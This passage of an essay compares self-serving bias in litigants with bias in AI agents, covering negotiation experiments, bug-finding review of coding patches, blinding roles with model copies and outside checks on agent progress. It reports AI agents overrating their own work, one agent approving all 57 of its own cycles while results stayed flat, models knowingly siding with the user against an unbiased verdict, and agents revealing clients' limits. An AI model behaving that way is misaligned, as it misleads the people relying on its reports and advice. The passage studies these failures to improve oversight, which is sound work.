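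A proper test should use new cases, because the judge's award of $30,560 has been published and a model might remember it. Experimenters could write perhaps fifty disputes in the same style, some with conflicting testimony and some with a document that largely settles the matter, and ask a judge to decide each one. The same model should represent both sides, so that a difference in ability can't explain a difference between the two sides' forecasts.

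Experiments with agents need to time the role assignment more carefully than the 1995 experiment with people did. That experiment couldn't separate the benefit of reading the file neutrally from the benefit of committing to a forecast early. Testing three groups of agents could separate these effects. One group would learn its role before reading the file, one after reading it but before making a forecast, and one only after making a forecast. Another copy of the model would read the same file with no role, as a control.

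Each agent would privately tell its own principal what award it expects, in dollars, and what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. Making a forecast could change how the agent bargains. With a model, the experimenters can avoid this by copying the conversation, asking for the forecast in the copy, and letting the original agent negotiate without having seen the question. They should also vary the order of the evidence and have a mediator ask for some of the forecasts, since the effect of a document's position or a tendency to please the client could otherwise be mistaken for role bias.

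The agents would then bargain under the original rules, so each side would pay $25,000 in fees if they never settled. Their principals would ask for the best result but set no limit. Agents in the supply-chain experiment settled almost every time, so the experimenters should also record the fees each pair pays. Those fees would reveal a delay even if every pair eventually agreed.

If 95% of pairs settled in one group and 90% in another, a study would need about 430 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The pairs would also need to negotiate a range of cases, because hundreds of runs of a single case might show only that the model misreads that one file.

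The experimenters could test whether agents act on their estimates by telling some, at random, that an experienced colleague expects an award of $30,000 and telling the others $50,000. If the plaintiffs' agents given the higher figure set their minimum demand about $20,000 above that of those given the lower one, they would be acting on the estimate almost fully. If the difference were only $2,000, even a large bias would probably have little effect on settlement.

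| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' agents forecast more than the neutral reader and defendants' agents less. Pairs who learn their roles early settle less often. | Agents show the human bias, and it prevents deals |
| Forecasts differ in the same way, but settlement doesn't change | Agents are biased but don't act on it |
| Both sides' forecasts match the neutral reader's | Having a role doesn't bias the forecast, even if talks often fail |
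| Both sides forecast more than the neutral reader | Having any role raises the figure, but not in favour of the agent's side |
| Plaintiffs' agents forecast less than the neutral reader and defendants' agents more | Agents are too pessimistic about their own side |

The first result would be more convincing if controlling for the forecasts removed the difference in settlement, as controlling for the students' perceptions did in 1995. If the difference remained, learning the role early might be making agents more combative without changing what they believe. If the bias were just as large in the cases with a decisive document, that would suggest the agents were imitating confident lawyers rather than reading selectively.

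If the forecasts differ but nearly every pair settles, the experimenters should repeat the test with agents told to hold out for what they think the case is worth. Firmer bargaining would probably reduce settlement in every group. A much larger drop in settlement among the agents that learned their role before reading would suggest that the bias was already present in the first test but did no harm because the agents gave in.

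## Asking a party to list the weaknesses in its own case

In the 1995 experiment, people settled more often when they read the case file before learning their role. Real litigants can't do this, because a motorcyclist knows from the moment of the crash which side he is on. In 1997, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff therefore tried a remedy for people who already had a side, which was to ask them for the weaknesses in their own case.

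Babcock and colleagues reused the motorcycle accident case, with the same bargaining rules and judge's award. The participants were 98 MBA students at Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. Twenty-six pairs bargained as in the earlier experiments. In the other 23 pairs, both students first read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The researchers then asked them to think carefully about those weaknesses and write them down.

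| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average rounds to settle (no deal counts as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's forecast of the award minus the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The percentages represent nine pairs that failed to reach a deal in one group and one pair in the other. If the list had made no difference, the second group would have had at most one of the ten failures in only about 1 in 100 experiments. But with two more failures in that group, the difference in settlement rates would not have been statistically significant. The list probably helped, but 49 pairs are too few to tell how much.

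Babcock and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support their claim that students who considered their weaknesses showed no self-serving bias. The $4,676 gap in forecasts had a standard error of $6,091, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −$8,000 to $17,000. That range includes the $14,527 gap from the 1993 experiment, which was taken as clear evidence of bias.

Even with the list, the two students in a pair still made widely different forecasts, but the defendant now expected the higher award about as often as the plaintiff did. Pairs in which the defendant expects the higher award can settle easily, since the defendant is willing to pay more than the plaintiff hopes to win in court.

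Pairs whose forecasts were further apart took longer to settle without the list, but this relationship disappeared with it. Most pairs with the list settled quickly, so there may have been too little variation in settlement time for the relationship to show. The exercise may also have made students more willing to compromise without changing what they expected from the judge. For example, a plaintiff who has just written that her medical bills look exaggerated may feel less entitled to hold out.

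### What the instructions gave away

Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Babcock and colleagues again reply that the students would not have risked their grades to play a stubborn litigant.

This is a fair reply about the students who made no list, but the instructions to those who did make one raise a different problem. Stark and Milyavsky, who had the original materials, reproduce a longer version of these instructions than the published article does. In it, students first read that plaintiffs' answers in this case are typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. They then read that pairs with a large difference are more likely to end up in court and pay legal fees, because each side holds out for what it sincerely thinks is fair.

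A plaintiff who read this could have taken $10,000 off her forecast, and a defendant could have added $10,000 to his, without thinking about the accident. Those adjustments would have made the gap $20,000 smaller, and it was in fact $17,107 smaller. The students also had a reason to use the hint, since accurate forecasts earned a reward.

The experiment tested a warning, a rough estimate of the error ($20,000) and the list together. Warnings without a list had failed, which suggests that the list mattered, but that evidence is conclusive only if those warnings also included the estimate.

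### Law students and practising lawyers

Stark and Milyavsky gave a similar prompt to about half of their 468 law students, who acted as lawyers in the same accident case. They removed one sentence that they thought too suggestive, but still told the students about the bias. They also raised all the sums by 50% to allow for inflation.

| Plaintiff's lawyers minus defendant's lawyers | No list | List of weaknesses |
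|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The students mostly took the exercise seriously. One acting for the plaintiff noted that his client had not seen a doctor until months after the accident, and one acting for the defendant noted that his client could remember hardly anything. Yet the students who listed weaknesses disagreed about a fair settlement almost as much as those who made no list.

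The effect on forecasts is less certain than it looks in the table. The gap without a list was marginally significant, and a difference between the two groups as large as $11,237 would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The evidence that the prompt affected forecasts more than fairness judgments is stronger (p = 0.02).

In 1997, Babcock and colleagues asked for both forecasts and fairness judgments but reported only the forecasts, so we can't tell from their result whether the list changed anyone's idea of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky also changed the fairness question. Babcock's students had to say what a neutral third party would find fair, while the law students gave their own opinion, "irrespective of the judge's award". A list of weaknesses mostly gives reasons why a judge might rule against you, and someone can accept all of them and still think the judge would be wrong.

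In the 1993 experiment, disagreement about fairness predicted impasse slightly better than disagreement about the award did. A litigant whose forecast of the award has become realistic may still reject an offer she considers unfair.

The remedy may be weaker still for lawyers with real clients. Stark and Milyavsky report that Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases. Goodman-Delahunty's team suggested that lawyers with more invested in a case may be harder to debias. *Giving Reasons Pro Et Contra as a Debiasing Technique* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 239 Swedish judges on a related technique, giving reasons on both sides. The technique had only a small effect when the judges decided how far a witness's old conviction affected his credibility.

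Long practice at seeing both sides might help more than listing weaknesses once. Frenkel and Stark (2015), in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, discuss a study of more than 2,000 California lawsuits that went to trial after settlement talks failed. Plaintiffs in personal injury cases had turned down an offer about as good as the trial result or better 53.2% of the time, compared with 45.2% in cases involving a lawyer who also worked as a mediator. For defendants, the figures were 26.3% and 16.8%. But the lawyers who worked as mediators had chosen to do so, and may have been more even-handed to begin with.

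### Warnings and the other side's point of view

Before trying the list, the researchers warned people about the bias, but this changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. According to Babcock and colleagues, the people who were warned expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

People generally think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* describes experiments in which people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American or their classmates. Other researchers replicated the result in 2021. Warning a negotiator about self-serving bias might even do some harm, because someone who has just learned that litigants exaggerate has a new reason to dismiss what the other side tells her.

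Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to work either. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to judge evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime. Telling them to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially did not reduce their bias, but telling them to "consider the opposite" did. Babcock and colleagues report that with this second instruction, the bias in how people took in new evidence disappeared.

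Someone who already believes she is being fair has nothing to change when told to be fair, but asking her to consider the opposite gives her something new to do. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people became less overconfident about their answers when they listed reasons they might be wrong. They concluded that overconfidence comes partly from neglecting evidence against one's view. This research led Babcock and colleagues to try asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case.

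Scientific American's account of an interview with Loewenstein reports that writing about the other side's point of view did not work, while listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit". That phrase understates the effect, as impasse fell from 35% to 4%. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude in their review that debiasing can reduce impasses, but the two exercises cover much the same evidence and the choice between them evidently matters.

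The essay may have failed where the list worked because people treat the opponent's case as something to rebut. A plaintiff can write a persuasive page about her own careless driving "from the defendant's point of view" while answering each point in her head. But when she names a weakness in her own case, she has already conceded that it is one. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

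Taking the other side's perspective can also backfire. Stark and Milyavsky suggest it as a remedy for biased fairness judgments, because it has made people's ideas about fair pay and fair shares less self-centred. *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, a 2006 paper they cite by Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman, reports that people who considered the others' point of view said a smaller share would be fair for themselves. But in a competitive setting they then took more, apparently because thinking about the others led them to expect selfish behaviour. Perspective taking can therefore make people's stated views of fairness less biased while making a deal less likely.

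### Asking a coding agent to find bugs

A coding agent can list the weaknesses in its work by reviewing a patch for faults. Kaddour and colleagues tested this kind of review on the same 100 programming tasks on which GPT, Gemini and Claude had overestimated their finished patches. The ordinary reviewer estimated the chance that a patch was correct. The other reviewer, running on the same model, was told to find problems, such as unusual inputs that would break the code, and to report them before giving its estimate.

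In one task, a patch to the book catalogue Open Library was supposed to make a missing identifier appear in search results, but it failed. It added one line, which requested the identifier from the database. The ordinary reviewer noticed that the line resembled the code for other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, saw that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

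Looking for weaknesses doesn't always work so well. An ordinary reviewer rated the authentication patch at 92%, and a bug-finding reviewer found only "minor concerns" and still rated it at 85%.

Overall, the share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The expected calibration error also fell for all three models.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Fall in estimates, working patches | Fall in estimates, failing patches |
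|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

### Better information or lower numbers

Most of these patches failed, so any instruction that lowered every estimate would have reduced the calibration error. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches. If the reviewer is finding real bugs, its estimates should fall further for the failing patches.

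GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for both, and its AUROC did not improve, so its reviewer was no better at identifying which patches to worry about. Subtracting 12 points from every original estimate would have achieved as much.

Kaddour and colleagues corrected the estimates from GPT's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to past estimates and outcomes and uses it to adjust new estimates. This cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a reviewer that answered 35% for every patch would also have had an error close to zero.

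For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell 13 and 8 points more for failing patches than for working ones, as one would hope if the reviewers had found real faults. But only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked, and differences this large could arise by chance 18% and 9% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues say that the prompt gives these two models "genuinely better signal", but they also say that neither result is statistically significant, which weakens that claim.

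Even if the improvement is real, some of it may come from extra effort rather than the wording. The bug-finding reviewers took an average of 23.4 steps and cost 52 cents per patch, while the ordinary ones took 12.7 steps and cost 23 cents. In Shen, Zhang and Wang's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted fewer wrong patches when it simply worked harder. Separating the effects of effort and wording would require making the ordinary reviewers take as many steps as the bug-finding ones.

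The bug-finding prompt also seemed to reduce false agreement between the models. They agreed on 44% of the tasks when reviewing for bugs, compared with 87% when forecasting before the work, and 38% of their shared predictions were right instead of 13%. But the bug-finding reviewers had seen a finished patch and the forecasters had not, so the prompt wasn't the only thing that changed. Lower estimates also lead to more predictions of failure, which are usually correct when most patches fail.

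None of this tests a remedy for self-serving bias in the strict sense. The reviewers judged patches in a new conversation, where models seem to favour their own work only slightly, and the prompt mainly reduced general overconfidence. To test whether it also reduces self-attribution bias, one could give both prompts to a model shown a patch as its own earlier answer and to a model shown the same patch as the user's. If the prompt that reduced overconfidence also reduces this bias, it should lower the first model's ratings of failing patches more than the second's.

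### Listing weaknesses for an agent's client

An agent advising a litigant could easily get the same instruction as the MBA students, to list the weaknesses in its own side's case. A uniform shift in its estimates could help there, although such a shift was useless for ranking GPT's patches.

Suppose again that a neutral reader values the unpaid invoice at $50,000, while the supplier's agent forecasts $58,000 and the customer's agent $42,000. If the prompt moves each forecast $8,000 against the agent's own client, both agents arrive at $50,000 and the gap closes, even if neither has learned anything about the contract. The students in 1997 knew roughly how large the usual gap was, so they may have made a similar adjustment.

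The same shift would harm the client of an agent that had no bias. If the supplier's agent already forecasts $50,000, the prompt lowers its forecast to $42,000. Settling would save the supplier $5,000 in legal fees, so she should refuse anything below $45,000, but her agent would advise her to accept as little as $37,000. The two sides would settle more often, so the prompt would look successful in a study that counted only settlements. The supplier would be worse off, particularly if the customer's agent hadn't received the same prompt.

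This worry is realistic because models aren't all biased in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already biased against itself when it had to argue about its own replacement. So a developer should compare an agent's forecasts with a neutral reader's before deciding that the agent needs more self-criticism.

Self-criticism can also make a model abandon correct work. Kaddour and colleagues cite research by Huang and others (2024), who found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often do worse after trying. Stechly and others (2024) found a significant collapse in performance when models criticised their own plans. In the bug-finding experiment, the estimates for working patches fell by 5 to 11 points. That drop is tolerable if an engineer only uses the estimates to decide what to check first, but an agent that rewrites whatever it doubts could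 replace a correct patch with a broken one.

A party with a strong case may have no weaknesses worth listing. A person in that position may write one line and stop, but a model will probably produce a full list for almost any case. If the model then gives weight to the number of points as well as their quality, a few trivial ones could lower a sound forecast. Including cases that a single document settles would be a good check. For example, if the contract plainly says that late delivery cancels the debt, listing weaknesses should lower the supplier's forecast if it was too high, but should not change the customer's correct forecast.

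It would also help to compare four prompts on the same disputes: a bare warning, the case for the other side, a list of the client's weaknesses, and a neutral summary of about the same length. Including the neutral summary would help measure how much of any benefit comes from rereading the file. The prompts should not state the usual size of the gap, because the agents could then adjust their numbers to match. Experimenters should ask the agents what settlement would be fair as well as what award they expect. If a list of weaknesses changed a model's forecast but not its view of a fair settlement, the model would resemble Stark and Milyavsky's law students.

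Babcock and colleagues thought courts could add the exercise to judges' existing pretrial meetings with the parties. They pointed out that neither the opponent nor the judge would see the lists, so the parties would have no reason to leave things out. But Liu's agents often told the other side the lowest offer their client would accept, and an agent with a list of its client's weaknesses in the same conversation could reveal those too. It would be safer to have a separate copy of the model write the list and the forecast, and to give the negotiating agent only the forecast.

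## Hiding roles and authorship, and using outside evidence

In the 1995 experiment, people settled more often when they read the case before learning their role. Outside an experiment, a motorcyclist who sues a driver can list the weaknesses in his own case, but he can't forget that it is his. A developer can hide a language model's role at any time by giving the same file to a fresh copy of the model and leaving out whose agent it is.

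People do badly when they try to imagine not knowing which side they are on, which Adam Smith described as taking the view of an impartial spectator. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out can't work out what they would have expected without knowing. The bias persists even when researchers tell people to correct for it.

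### Ignoring a fact, imagining not knowing it, and asking a copy

In experiments published in January 2026, Christian and Mazor tested whether models are better at this. They gave GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the person's race and gender. They also asked about each case with race and gender removed, which shows what the model would have decided without knowing them. Nobody can find this out about a human judge.

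They measured answers in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A shift of 1.34 would raise a model's chance of answering yes from 50% to 79%. The table gives the average distance between a model's answer and its blind answer, so smaller is better.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The case, with no instruction about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
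| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version in the same conversation, to judge as if it had never seen the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| The answer of a copy that never saw race or gender | under 1.34 | under 3.85 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers than giving no instruction did, and asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but they also changed how readily the models said yes regardless of group. GPT-4.1's distances look worse than they are, because a model that goes from 99% to 99.99% sure moves 4.6 points in log-odds without changing its decision.

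Only the copy's answer brought the models closer to their blind decisions, and with it their answers no longer differed significantly by race or gender. But the researchers had prepared the redacted cases themselves. When the models had to decide whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and their redactions often left in a "he" or "she" that revealed the person's gender. Developers should therefore redact the cases themselves rather than leave it to the agent.

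For the second half of the study, Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two people, over things like washing-up, loans and inheritances, and asked the models which side they would take. The prompt always contained both people's accounts in full. The researchers changed only the order of the accounts and which one they labelled as the user's.

GPT-4.1 supported a position 9.3 points more when it was the user's than when it was the other person's, and Qwen supported it 16.1 points more. Telling the models to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if they didn't know, left GPT-4.1 with a bias between 2.5 and 6.6 points and Qwen with a bias above 11. Telling GPT-4.1 not to favour the user just for asking overcorrected, producing a bias of 5.9 points against the user.

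The researchers then showed each model the verdict of a copy that had read about "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias much more than any instruction did, but some remained, because the models followed the copy selectively. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. (The paper also gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which can't be right if both of these are.)

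Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they saw an unbiased answer and overruled it. That may be too strong, because the label "my side" was still in the conversation and could have swayed the final answer in the same way as the original one, even if the model was not knowingly sycophantic. Either way, the practical lesson for developers is to use the copy's answer directly and not let the agent revise it.

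Both models are several generations old, and in the main tests they had to answer in a single word. Newer models that reason before answering may be better at ignoring a fact they have been given, but they would still have to do it well enough to outperform a copy that was never given it.

### Reviewing a patch in a new conversation

When an agent grades its own work, the developer should hide who did the work. The coding agent in the ten-task example put its chances of success at 80% on average, but only four of its ten patches passed. Its developer could send each patch to a copy of the model in a new conversation, along with the task and the existing code, but leave out the agent's plan, its progress notes and any message like "I have now fixed the login bug".

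Suppose the copy's estimates average 65%. If the whole 15-point drop falls on the six failing patches, their average estimate goes from 72.5% to 47.5%, while the four working patches stay at about 91%. The engineer then has a better idea of which patches to recheck. Hiding the author can't remove the other 25 points of overconfidence.

This pattern is plausible because Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 ranked its own patches much better when they arrived in a user's message. Direct tests of fresh review as a remedy are less encouraging. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its complaints that were about planted errors.

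A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new conversation. A developer who wants another review should therefore probably run it in a new conversation.

The records behind these numbers are not fully reliable. Song dropped one of the three runs of same-conversation review after discovering that 92% of that run's error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results. With that run included, fresh review would have been significantly better than a single ordinary review. The experiment may also understate the benefit of fresh review. The model had planted the errors in separate sessions, so a reviewer in the original conversation wasn't judging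 mistakes it had just made, the case where one would expect the most leniency.

### What a copy still shares with the original

A reviewer may still be able to tell whose work it is judging when the author's name is hidden. Some models can recognise their own writing, and a developer can't easily remove the style from code without changing the code. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent also has the same weights, and so the same gaps in its knowledge, which is probably a bigger problem than recognition.

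In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check answers in new conversations, without telling them which model had given each answer. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each model was. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would, at these ratios, accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

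This could happen without favouritism, because a model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. When a copy of the model answered the question again without seeing the earlier answer, it gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases. Hiding the earlier answer can't help in those cases, because the model makes the same mistake without seeing it.

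Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. If a fresh copy of the model disagrees with the original answer, the model turns the disagreement into a question about what the image shows, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on. Another copy looks at the image and answers that question without seeing either answer. The original answer stands only if this observation supports it. With this procedure, the rate at which models accepted wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. An early version caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the correct ones.

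A reviewer model from another developer might not miss the same errors as the original model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the planted errors and found that one fresh review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 85 of the 150, while two fresh reviews by Claude caught 64. This is partly because GPT-5.4 was a good reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than Claude did by itself, so switching to a different model doesn't always help.

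How much two models' errors overlap seems to depend on the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only about 21% when they checked agents' coding work. These results are compatible because the earlier study's main measure for multiple-choice questions was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which can be high even if they are seldom wrong on the same questions.

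A strict reviewer can also do harm. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own answers caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. They needed 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. The damage stayed small only because the model revising the answers kept the right answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections and changed it to a wrong one after the other three. A model that followed more of these rejections would have ended up less accurate than with no review.

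### Forecasting before the role is known

In bargaining, hiding roles means not telling the agent which side it represents. Suppose again that a neutral reader would value the unpaid invoice at $50,000, while the supplier's agent forecasts $58,000 and the customer's agent $42,000. Going to court would cost each side $5,000, so the supplier will refuse anything below $53,000 and the customer will refuse to pay more than $47,000. No settlement is acceptable to both, so they end up in court.

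Now suppose the supplier's software first gives two copies of the model the contract, the emails and the delivery records. The file refers to "the supplier" and "the customer" but doesn't reveal who is asking. One copy reads the supplier's documents first and the other reads the customer's first, because the order can affect a forecast. They forecast $48,000 and $52,000, and the software records the average, $50,000.

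The supplier's negotiating agent learns whom it represents only after the blind forecast is made. The supplier should now accept anything above $45,000, and the customer, whose agent is still biased, will pay up to $47,000, so they can settle. If the customer's side also used a blind forecast, they could settle anywhere between $45,000 and $55,000.

The supplier loses nothing by correcting only her own forecast, because any deal above $45,000 is better for her than an expected $50,000 minus $5,000 in fees. A blind forecast should also leave an unbiased agent's figure roughly unchanged, which is an advantage over listing weaknesses, since that can push the figure too low.

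A copy's blind spots also matter less here than in grading. If the model misreads the contract and gives both sides a forecast of $70,000, they can still settle because their forecasts agree. But the customer would overpay by about $20,000, which is a serious error.

Hiding the client is harder in a real case than in Christian and Mazor's disputes, where the researchers wrote both accounts from the same facts. A supplier's file will be full of her own complaints about the customer and may contain hardly anything from the other side. A copy that isn't told who is asking could still guess from the file, and it can't weigh documents it hasn't seen. If the supplier also has a warehouse log that the customer has never seen, including it reveals whose file this is, but leaving it out makes the forecast worse. The log should usually go in, because losing good evidence is worse than a modest bias.

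The agent must be told its role again when bargaining starts, because it can't negotiate without knowing whom it represents, and its bias may then return. Debaters whose instructions put their chances at exactly 50% began with that estimate but had raised it to 57% by the end, and Christian and Mazor's models were more willing to overrule a blind verdict when it went against the user. One safeguard is to hide the $45,000 limit from the agent and have a simple program block any lower settlement and flag any offer above it. The agent then can't reveal the limit to the customer or persuade itself to raise it.

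The forecast will sometimes need to change during the talks. If the customer produces a signed delivery note with a late date, the supplier's agent can easily explain it away. The software could instead add the note to the neutral file and ask a new blind copy for a forecast.

### Learning from failure

Blinding removes only the part of an error that comes from having a side or having written the work. To correct the rest, a model needs outside information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models reconsider their answers to multiple-choice questions. They were much more likely to revise wrong answers than right ones, but their accuracy didn't improve. When an outside signal identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for four of the models. They would have gained more by guessing at random among the remaining options, so a model told that its answer is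 wrong may still fail to correct it.

An agent might also learn from its past results. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. After each contract it accepted, the model saw whether its code had passed and how much money it had made or lost, and this information stayed in the conversation. Since it could solve about half of the tasks, a model that learned well should have lowered its estimates of success towards 50%.

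The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned much more by the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all of the Sonnet models, although it was larger. Every model was still overconfident at the end, despite failing about half the time.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but only about half by the fifth. It earned more because it began using its existing ability to tell which tasks it could solve, though that ability didn't improve. Suppose a model can solve five of ten tasks, and gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. Accepting all ten earns it nothing. If it accepts only the five it is most confident it can solve, and four of those are solvable, it earns $3.

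The instructions may partly explain this result. They told the models that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and urged them to be more judicious. A model that follows instructions closely might accept fewer contracts after a failure without having learned anything about its abilities. The models also learned nothing from contracts they declined, so a model that became too cautious would have had no way to find out.

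### Correcting estimates with past results

A developer can recalibrate the estimates statistically instead of relying on the model to draw the right lesson. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to their reviewers, converts an estimate *p* to

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the past results. For the ten tasks in the earlier example, *a* is about 1.57 and *b* about −3.37. The curve turns an estimate of 95% into 78%, 80% into 23% and 60% into 6%. The corrected estimates average 40%, which matches the four successes in ten. If the agent rates its next patch at 90%, a figure it has never given before, the engineer should read that as 52%.

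Ten tasks are far too few to fit a reliable curve, and a real system would need hundreds. Recalibration can't help the engineer decide which patch to check first, because it keeps the estimates in the same order as long as *a* is positive. It also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so a curve fitted to easy repairs will mislead her when the agent moves to a harder project or the developer replaces the model.

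Separate curves would let recalibration correct self-serving bias in particular. If the same patches pass 40% of the time, and the model's estimate is 80% when they are presented as its own and 65% when they are presented as someone else's, each kind of estimate needs its own correction. A negotiating agent would need one curve for when it represents the claimant and another for when it represents the other side.

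A developer can run the tests on every patch, but only lawsuits that fail to settle get a verdict, and those are disproportionately the cases in which someone was too optimistic. A correction fitted to verdicts alone would therefore overestimate the usual bias and make agents too pessimistic in ordinary disputes. Asking a judge to decide a random sample of cases, including settled ones, would avoid this.

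Barkan and colleagues mention a related method by Fang and others, who put a summary of the model's past successes and failures into the prompt. The model makes the correction itself, so this method might also improve the ranking if the model identifies which kinds of task it fails. The contract experiment suggests that some models would make little use of the summary.

### Checks outside the loop

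An agent needs no forecast when it can get a real result for each piece of work. Park and Choi propose that long-running agents should never decide for themselves whether they have made progress. Instead, a separate program should look up the result in a place the agent can't change, such as a database of sign-ups. If nothing has improved, the program writes a rejection that the agent must read before starting its next attempt.

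Their website experiment tested the central part of this proposal. An agent edited a site that began with 33 simulated sign-ups, and different judges decided which edits to keep.

| Who decided whether to keep a change | Sign-ups, best version | Sign-ups, final version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 100 | 87 |
| The simulator | 113 | 113 |
| The simulator, which told the agent only "accepted" or "rejected" | 110 | 110 |

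The final site got 47% more sign-ups when the simulator decided which changes to keep than when the agent did. The agent proposed harmful or useless changes equally often under all three judges, but the simulator rejected them. Telling the agent the exact number of sign-ups made little difference, which suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting those changes and not from the feedback.

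Part of this result was inevitable because the simulator both chose which changes to keep and measured success. It kept only improvements, so a run it guided could never finish below its best version. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because each judge had only three runs and the simulator-guided runs ended with between 92 and 130 sign-ups.

Real measurements are noisier, too. Park and Choi used the same imaginary visitors every time, so even a loss of one sign-up was visible. On a real site with about 100 sign-ups a week, the count would vary by about 10 by chance. One of the agent's harmful edits reduced sign-ups by 23, but others reduced them by only 6 or 1. To catch the smaller losses, an outside check would need several weeks per edit or many more visitors. It would also reject useful maintenance that doesn't raise sign-ups.

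A website whose agent had judged its own progress for six weeks prompted Park and Choi to run the experiment. The agent had approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. When an outside check replaced its self-evaluation, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is one anecdote without a comparison group, but it shows that an agent can keep approving its own work for weeks when nobody looks at the results.

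### Telling the worker or only the lawyer

For a person in a lawsuit, the closest thing to an outside check is the record of similar cases. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested this in the Mexico City Labour Court, where dismissed workers sue for severance pay. In the first phase of the experiment, the workers' side put its chance of winning at 79% on average, and the firms' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These add up to 147%, and a statistical model estimated the workers' chance at 41%.

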